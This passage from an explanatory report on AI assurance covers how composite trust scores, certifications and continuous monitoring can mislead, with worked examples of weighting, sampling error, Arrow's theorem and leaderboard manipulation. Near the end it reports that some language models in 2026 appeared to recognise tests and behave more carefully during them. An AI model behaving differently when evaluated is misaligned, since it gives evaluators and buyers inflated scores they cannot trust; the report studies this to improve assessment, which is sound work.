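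The proposal includes a minimum level of risk control, which would help if it applied to each serious harm separately. Even then, a higher tier could mean a larger benefit or just better proof of a small one. To let buyers rank systems fairly, a certifier would need to compare only systems for the same use and publish the results behind each tier. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warns that poorly constructed third-party assessment could protect AI companies more than the public.

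### Continuous assurance of agents

A certificate can quickly go out of date when a system changes every week. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)*, posted in March 2026, proposes continuous assurance for AI agents, some of which exist for only seconds. The idea comes from cybersecurity, where companies replaced periodic inspections with constant monitoring of their defences.

The framework divides a claim into objectives, risks and tests. Software collects a stream of successes and failures from each test and calculates the success rate. At each higher level, it takes a weighted average and checks it against a threshold. Management sees the overall result as red, amber or green. Since the calculation is automatic, it can run daily or after every change.

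In the main example, a fictitious Australian firm with 2,000 staff uses Microsoft's Copilot assistant and an agent that answers questions about company policy:

| Branch | Tests and success rates | Weighted average | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data protection (weight 0.6) | File labels 0.78; rules against leaks 0.85; logging 0.95; control of outside AI tools 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.80 | Pass |
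| User interaction (weight 0.4) | Simulated attacks 0.70; live protection 0.80; access control 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.80 | Fail |
| **Whole claim** | | **0.818** | **0.80** | **"Green with Exceptions"** |

The claim is that the system resists attack, yet three of ten simulated attacks succeeded. The claim is still green because good data protection makes up for the failure. If data protection were perfect and the other tests stayed the same, the claim would remain green even if 84% of the attacks succeeded.

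The result also depends on whether each branch passes its verdict or its average to the next level, which the proposal leaves unclear. The general description uses verdicts, but the example uses averages. With verdicts, the firm would score 1 for data protection and 0 for user interaction, and the total would be 0.60, well below the threshold.

A simpler example in the same paper has one claim and one test, which checks daily whether a model's performance has drifted. The test should succeed 95% of the time but succeeds only 90% of the time. The claim is still green because its threshold is lower than the test's.

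The proposal acknowledges the danger of masking. Each failed branch creates a record and an obligation to fix the problem, which is meant to keep the failure visible. The engineer who receives the record will see it, but a director or customer who sees only green lights may never learn of the failure. A better rule would prevent a claim from being green while a critical branch is failing, much like the cap on a numerical score.

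Continuous testing keeps evidence up to date but can't correct a bad rule for combining it. It also doesn't suit everything that needs assessing. Brundage and colleagues recommend monitoring a system's behaviour constantly, reviewing releases and incidents as they happen, and examining things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, once or twice a year.

### What each form lets a reader decide

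Four forms of result have come up in this section, and they support different decisions:

| Form | What a reader can decide | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Profile: a separate result for each attribute | Which system best fits the reader's own priorities | An overall order, unless one system is at least as good on everything |
| Grade: one category for the whole system | Which of many products deserve a closer look | Differences within a grade, and which weakness determined it |
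| Pass mark: acceptable or not | Whether to allow a use | How close the result was, and which passing system is better |
| Argument: claim, reasons, evidence and objections | Whether the reasons hold for the reader's own use, and what would overturn them | A quick comparison |

A grade is the easiest to misuse, because people can mistake it for an answer to questions that need one of the other three forms. The hospital can safely use grades to shorten a list of tools if it can also see the profile behind each grade. It could rule out tools that miss more cases than it allows, compare the profiles of the rest, and ask for a full argument only from the supplier it intends to choose, so that it pays for this expensive form only once.

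### What an assurance report must state

Readers can't interpret any of these results without knowing what the assessor examined. In September 2026, leading AI companies signed a White House accord that calls for outside auditors or evaluators. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could meet the same commitment with very different assessments. Desai's firm sells AI assurance and would benefit from stricter rules, but the point is sound. Desai also warns that customers may mistake a favourable report with a narrow scope for an endorsement of the whole system.

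The report template by Kim and colleagues names the date, the people interviewed and the documents reviewed. Brundage and colleagues add the level of assurance, anything excluded and why, and the conditions under which a finding stops being valid. For the hospital's X-ray tool, the essential entries might be:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | Missed cases, and the difference between men and women; excludes privacy and security, which another team is assessing |
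| Version | Software 4.2 with the supplier's standard settings |
| Conditions | Frontal images of adults from the hospital's fixed scanners, with a radiologist reading every image |
| Date | Tested 2–20 November 2026; lapses after 12 months, or sooner if the software or a scanner changes |
| Evidence not seen | Training data, the supplier's own failed tests, and any results from portable scanners |
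| Basis of the findings | The assessor ran the tests but relied on the supplier's word about the training data |
| Assessor's interests | The supplier paid a fixed fee; the assessor had no part in designing the tool |

The entry on interests is necessary because companies still choose who checks them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* observes that safety claims for AI rely entirely on companies' own evaluations or on assessors the companies select.

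Suppliers have the most reason to leave out the entry on evidence the assessor did not see. A missing document might have changed the verdict, so the report should state whether the assessor asked for it and what reason the supplier gave for refusing. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification, as financial auditing standards already provide. This would stop suppliers from avoiding a bad grade by withholding documents.

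## Testing whether a combined score can be relied on

With equal weights, the weighted sum gives the lender's three systems totals of 0.720 for C, 0.707 for B and 0.647 for A. C leads B by only 0.013, so before buying C, the lender should find out how easily that lead could disappear.

### Sampling error

The totals come from a sample of applications, and another sample would give slightly different totals. Suppose the lender tested robustness on 1,000 corrupted applications and C got 67% right, with a 95% confidence interval from 64.1% to 69.9%. Each percentage point is worth 0.02 on the robustness scale, so C's robustness score could lie between 0.28 and 0.40. Robustness makes up a third of the total, so C's total could lie between 0.701 and 0.739, a range that includes B's total.

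This comparison is a little too pessimistic, because both systems processed the same applications and an unusually hard batch would lower both scores. The lender should instead calculate an interval for the difference between the two scores. Suppose that B alone was right on 130 of the applications and C alone was right on 40. B's advantage is then 9 points, with an interval from 6.5 to 11.5. This puts C's lead in the total between −0.003 and 0.030, so the test doesn't quite establish that C is ahead, even if every other measure is exact.

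The other measures are inexact, and fairness is the least exact of them. Suppose C approves 291 of 300 creditworthy applicants in one group and 285 of 300 in the other. The gap is 2 points, but the interval runs from −1.1 to 5.1. A gap of 5.1 points would cut C's fairness score from 0.90 to 0.74 and its total to 0.668, well below B's. The scale amplifies sampling error, since each point of error moves the fairness score by 0.05. Chance also makes fair systems look slightly unfair. In samples of this size, a system that really approves 96% of both groups would show an average gap of 1.3 points in one direction or the other and score about 0.94 instead of 1.

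To combine all these errors, the lender can use a bootstrap. A program draws a new set of applications at random from the real ones, allowing repeats, and recalculates every measure and total. It does this thousands of times and counts how often C comes first. Because the program calculates all the measures from the same draw, the method accounts for errors that affect several of them at once.

In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) applied a bootstrap to results from HELM, a collection of language-model tests run by Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models. They ranked groups of models by accuracy, speed and length of answer on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects. When they resampled the questions, the original winner still beat every other model in 87.1% of samples on average, but the full ranking stayed the same in only 75.6%. The winner is therefore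 more reliable than the order of the rest. Readers can't judge the reliability of either from a total published without an interval, such as NIST's pilot index.

### Weights, scales and rules

More test data would shrink the sampling error but wouldn't settle how much robustness should count. If robustness has a weight of w and the other two attributes share the rest equally, the totals are:

- A: 0.67 × (1 − w) + 0.60 × w
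- B: 0.80 × (1 − w) + 0.52 × w
- C: 0.91 × (1 − w) + 0.34 × w

C comes first if w is below about 0.38, B if it is between 0.38 and 0.62, and A if it is higher. Equal weighting puts w at 0.33, so the lender's choice would change if it considered robustness only slightly more important than the other attributes.

Changing one weight at a time can miss the effect of several choices together. The OECD handbook on composite indicators, written with the European Commission's research centre, therefore recommends a simulation:

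1. List every choice that a reasonable assessor could have made differently, such as which measures to include, how to scale and weight them, and which aggregation rule to use.
2. Give each alternative a probability.
3. Pick one alternative for each choice at random and recalculate the ranking.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and record how often each system takes each place.

Suppose the lender decides that every attribute should have a weight of at least 0.2, and treats all such sets of weights as equally likely. It can't decide between the weighted sum and the geometric mean.

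| | A first | B first | C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0% | 30% | 70% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 84% | 16% |
| Either rule, equally likely | 0% | 57% | 43% |

The lender can safely drop A, but can't choose between B and C on the total alone. The ranking also depends on the scale used to score the gap. If the score reached 0 at a gap of 0.15 rather than 0.20, C would come first in 78% of the draws for the weighted sum.

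The simulation is a form of uncertainty analysis, which shows how far the result varies. Sensitivity analysis then divides that variation among the choices that cause it. A common measure is:

S = V(E(Y | X)) / V(Y)

Y is the result, X is one of the choices, E is an average and V is a variance. S is the share of the variance that would disappear, on average, if the assessor settled X. For the lender, let Y be 1 when B comes first and 0 otherwise. The weights then account for 45% of the variance and the rule for 30%, so settling the weights would reduce the variance more. The other 25% comes from their interaction, since some weights put B first under one rule but not the other.

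*Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (Campello, Pelegrina and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar simulation to rank countries by AI capacity. The method can also find the weights that put a given option first. If the lender allows any weights and averages the sets that give B the highest weighted sum, it gets 0.15 for accuracy, 0.34 for fairness and 0.51 for robustness. A buyer with roughly those priorities should choose B.

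The percentages are shares of the weights considered, not probabilities that one system is better, and they depend on which weights the assessor allows. When weights can be as low as 0, A wins the weighted sum in 22% of draws and B in 19%, but A never wins when each weight is at least 0.2. The assessor should therefore fix the range of weights before running the simulation and justify it.

The handbook applies its method to the Technology Achievement Index, which ranks countries on eight indicators such as patents and internet use. The simulation varied the scaling method, the aggregation rule, the weighting method and the expert who supplied the weights, and sometimes left out an indicator. On average, the 23 countries moved almost three places from their original ranks. The Netherlands ranked around sixth under one combination of aggregation rule and weighting method and around sixteenth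 under another.

| Choice | Share of variance on its own | Share including interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregation rule | 25% | 43% |
| Leaving out an indicator | 15% | 44% |
| Expert | 7% | 40% |
| Weighting method | 4% | 33% |
| Scaling method | 0% | 1% |

The second column totals more than 100% because each interaction counts towards every choice involved. The shares describe the average shift in rank. About half of the variance came from interactions, which an assessor would have missed by changing one choice at a time. The ranking became much steadier when the analysts used only a weighted sum, so the OECD recommends that developers agree on the rule first.

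The effect of scaling may not be as small in AI assurance. The analysts chose among min-max scaling, z-scores and raw values, whereas the lender chooses which gap is unacceptable. The earlier comparison of scales showed that the lender's choice alone can move A from first place to last.

The same index shows that an indicator's weight is a poor guide to its influence on the ranking. Telephones and electricity together had a quarter of the weight, but when the analysts removed both, 18 of the 23 countries kept their ranks and none moved more than two places. *Weights as Importance in Composite Indicators* (2011) reports important discrepancies involving declared weights in most such indices. An assessor who says that fairness counts for a third of a score should check how the ranking changes when fairness is removed.

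The aggregation rule affects the ranking of AI models more on some benchmarks than on others. *Position* (2026) compares two rankings of 54 models on ten HELM tests, one by mean score and one by weakest result. The rankings had a correlation of 0.89, but their top fives had no model in common and one model moved 21 places. In *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark for handling long texts, none of the 26 models moved more than three places when the score was switched among three kinds of mean. The HELM comparison shows that a high correlation over a whole list is weak evidence about the few systems a buyer is considering, so the buyer should check those directly.

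### Dependence on the systems compared

A ranking can also depend on which systems are included, as with the rank reversals that min-max scaling causes. HELM's history is an example. According to *HELM Lite* (Liang, Mai and colleagues, 2023), the original November 2022 version aimed to test every available language model on several kinds of metric, including accuracy, calibration, fairness and toxicity. Because these metrics had different scales, HELM used the mean win rate, which is the share of the other models that a model beats on each task, averaged over all tasks.

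The mean win rate needs no common scale, but every score depends on the opponents. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, illustrate this with nine tasks. The table calls their first three models P, Q and R, and their later addition S:

| Tasks | Order of three models | Order after S joins |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | P, Q, R | P, Q, S, R |
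| 3 | Q, R, P | Q, S, R, P |
| 2 | R, P, Q | R, P, Q, S |

Before S joins, P and Q have 10 wins each and R has 7. Afterwards, Q has 19 wins, P has 16 and R has 9. (The paper lists 17 wins for P, an error that doesn't affect the order.) Q now leads P, although their order on each task hasn't changed.

This happens with real models too. Gordienko and colleagues ranked 15 models on MMLU's world history questions by their average rank for accuracy, speed and answer length. Claude 3 Opus ranked above GPT-3.5, but the two swapped places when they added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15. They found similar reversals in 44 of MMLU's 57 subjects.

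In 2025, a new HELM leaderboard replaced the mean win rate with the mean score, partly for this reason. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Arabic*, a leaderboard from December 2025, also reports mean scores. HELM is now in maintenance mode, according to Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*.

One alternative is to compare two models at a time and prefer the one that wins on more metrics. A third model can't affect that result, but the results may form a cycle, so that no ranking agrees with all of them. On MMLU's formal logic questions, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and brevity, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and brevity.

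The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that some such problem is unavoidable when a rule uses only rankings. Applied to benchmarks with at least three models, his theorem means that no rule can always produce a consistent overall order and also meet four conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of rankings.
- If every task puts one model above another, so does the overall ranking.
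- No single task always determines the overall ranking.
- The overall order of two models depends only on how the tasks order those two.

The mean win rate breaks the last condition, and pairwise majority fails to produce a consistent order in some cases.

The theorem applies only to rules that ignore the size of the differences between scores, so it doesn't show that every combined ranking is arbitrary. For example, it doesn't apply to the lender's weighted sum with fixed anchors, though the lender has to justify those anchors. Even when a rule is covered by the theorem, the problem may not occur in a particular set of results, because real metrics don't produce every possible combination of rankings.

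Pairwise majority always gives a consistent order when the number of metrics is odd and their rankings are single-peaked. Rankings are single-peaked if the models can be lined up, perhaps from smallest to largest, so that each metric ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and metrics on MMLU and found this pattern in all 57 subjects for 41% of the combinations. The figure was 99% when every metric was a version of accuracy and 33% when speed or length was included.

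Even without such a pattern, the results may be consistent. In another collection, OpenML, only 4 of 80 datasets met one of the conditions that guarantee a consistent order, but 40 had a consistent order. In 21 more, one model beat all the others even though the full ranking was inconsistent. A buyer should therefore check the actual results before giving up on a ranking.

Zhang and Hardt also measured how stable existing benchmarks are. They defined diversity as the extent to which tasks rank models differently, from 0 when the rankings are identical to 1 when they agree no more than chance. For seven benchmarks that average scores, they replaced some of the correct answers with random ones and searched for the mixture that changed the overall ranking most. For eleven that use win rates, they took the top fifth of the models and searched for the models whose addition changed their order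 most.

More diverse benchmarks were less stable. The correlation between diversity and the share of pairs of models that changed order was 0.96 for the averaged benchmarks and 0.61 for the others. In more than half of the win-rate benchmarks, adding models moved at least one top model by half the length of the ranking or more.

The first experiment allowed changes that few people would call irrelevant. Randomising half of a task's answers roughly halves the differences between models on that task, which has the same effect on the average as halving the task's weight. The search could randomise 99% of the answers or more, which almost removes the task. But even when at least 10% of the answers stayed intact, some model still moved by between 18% and 71% of the length of the ranking, depending on the benchmark.

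Some of this trade-off is inevitable, because changing the weights cannot alter a ranking on which all tasks agree. This is a problem for trust scores, which deliberately combine unlike attributes. The lender could make its ranking more stable by replacing robustness with a second test of accuracy, but it would learn nothing about corrupted applications. It is better to keep the different measures and accept that some rankings will be close.

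### Whether the score measures what its name suggests

A combined score can pass all these checks and still have low construct validity, which is the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is named after. For example, the lender may have repayment records only for people it approved in the past. Its fairness test then leaves out everyone it wrongly rejected, who are the people a fairness measure most needs to cover.

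*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) summarises two recent papers that give reason for caution. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) argue that a benchmark result alone measures, at best, performance on a particular dataset and problem, and that any broader claim needs further assumptions. Diddee and colleagues (2026) show that benchmarks which seem to test the same ability can rank models differently. The results of Desai and colleagues on tests of bias and ethics, described earlier, also give reason for caution.

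An assessor can look for such problems by checking whether different tests of the same attribute give similar results, and whether tests of different attributes agree only because they share a format or a judge. The assessor can also plant a known fault. For example, the lender could take a copy of System C, make it reject a tenth of one group's creditworthy applicants at random, and check that the fairness score falls. If the score hardly changes, it isn't measuring what the lender cares about.

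The OECD also suggests working backwards from the available indicators, by asking what concept they would measure well and whether that concept is useful. The lender's robustness test covers errors such as mistyped incomes, so "tolerance of data-entry errors" would be a more accurate name than "robustness". With the narrower name, a manager is less likely to assume that the system can also cope with a recession or deliberate fraud.

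### Whether test results carry over to use

Developers who know how a score is calculated can raise it without improving the system much. System A's score would equal System C's if its supplier reduced the measured gap from 10 points to 5.6. A supplier with access to the test applications could do this by adjusting the approval thresholds to narrow the gap on those applications, regardless of the effect on real applicants.

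Gordienko and colleagues calculated how many tasks a developer would have to train a model on to put it at the top of a leaderboard. For a ranking by mean score, the best strategy is to start with the tasks that have the most room for improvement. Suppose a model trails the leader by an average of 2 points over 57 subjects, or 114 points in total. If it scores 60% on three subjects, perfect scores on those three would add 120 points and put it in first place.

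| Aggregation rule | MMLU: typical number of subjects needed, out of 57 | BIG-Bench Hard: typical number of tasks needed, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 16 | 13 |
| Median score | 23 | 12 |
| Pairwise majority | 29 | 12 |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 | 22 |

The calculation assumes that training on a task produces a perfect score there and has no effect on other tasks, so real manipulation would probably be harder. The top of the table is more vulnerable than the typical figures suggest. On MMLU, three of the 22 models could reach first place under the mean score if trained on five subjects or fewer.

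The mean win rate was the hardest rule to manipulate in this way, but it is also the rule whose scores can change when irrelevant models are added or removed. Which weakness matters more depends on the use. Manipulation is a bigger risk on a public leaderboard, where developers want to win, than in a lender's private test. The lender has more reason to want scores that stay the same when a supplier withdraws.

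Developers can also prepare a model for a type of test without using the actual questions, which a search for leaked questions wouldn't detect. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that measurement trees may reduce such problems, partly because they make a metric more transparent and can include evidence from real use. The evidence from use should help, but transparency also lets developers see which results are easiest to improve. It is safer to publish the method but keep some of the test cases secret and replace them regularly. If a system does much worse on the new cases than on equally difficult old ones, the old score was probably inflated.

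In 2026, evaluators saw signs that certain language models could recognise when they were being tested. A model that behaves more carefully during tests will get a score that is too good, and a larger sample won't correct it, because the error is always in the same direction. Assessors can make tests look more like ordinary work and compare the results with records of actual use. If the two differ, the score is a poor guide to what users will experience, though this doesn't prove that the model recognised the test, since real tasks may be harder.

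### Whether the score predicts harm

A high trust score should mean fewer incidents later. The published accounts of the welding challenge's trust score, NIST's index and AgentAudit report how systems performed during evaluation, but don't track which of those systems later caused harm. The survey by Rismani and colleagues found that the evidence for individual measures is thin too. Unless the publisher can supply evidence that higher scores predict fewer incidents, readers shouldn't assume that a system scoring 85 will have fewer than one scoring 70.

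The OECD recommends comparing a composite with outcomes it should be related to. For instance, countries with high scores on the Technology Achievement Index tend to have a high GDP per person, though Norway is an exception because of its oil revenue. This kind of comparison can reveal an index that makes no sense, but it doesn't test whether the index predicts outcomes, because wealth may cause technological achievement as well as result from it, and both figures come from about the same time.

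A proper test would record the scores first and count incidents afterwards. It would need a lot of data, because serious incidents are usually rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between one harmful error per 1,000 decisions and two, an assessor would need about 23,500 decisions from each system. The test would also need many systems, because if the lender followed only three, a score unrelated to incidents would still rank them correctly by chance one time in six.

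Differences in how systems are used could also mislead the assessor. A lender might let its highest-scoring system decide large loans without supervision but have staff check every decision by a weaker one, so the better system could cause more harm. The assessor would have to compare systems with similar tasks and supervision. They would also have to check whether the combined score predicted incidents better than its best single component did. If the miss rate alone predicted harm just as well, combining it with other measures would not improve the forecast.

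Some combined scores don't have to pass this test because they only express what stakeholders prefer. But a supplier that uses a combined score as evidence of low risk is making a prediction, and a buyer is entitled to ask how accurate earlier predictions were.

### A checklist for a finished score

Someone who receives a finished score may not be able to rerun the tests, but can still ask for the following:

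| Ask for | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| The separate scores behind the total | The publisher releases only the total |
| A confidence interval for the lead over the nearest rival | The interval includes 0 |
| Results with other reasonable weights, scales and rules | First place changes hands |
| The ranking with some systems removed | The remaining systems change order |
| The exact test behind each attribute's name | The name covers much more than the test |
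| Results on cases the developer has never seen | The score falls sharply |
| Records from real use, with details of supervision | The supplier claims low risk but has no such records |
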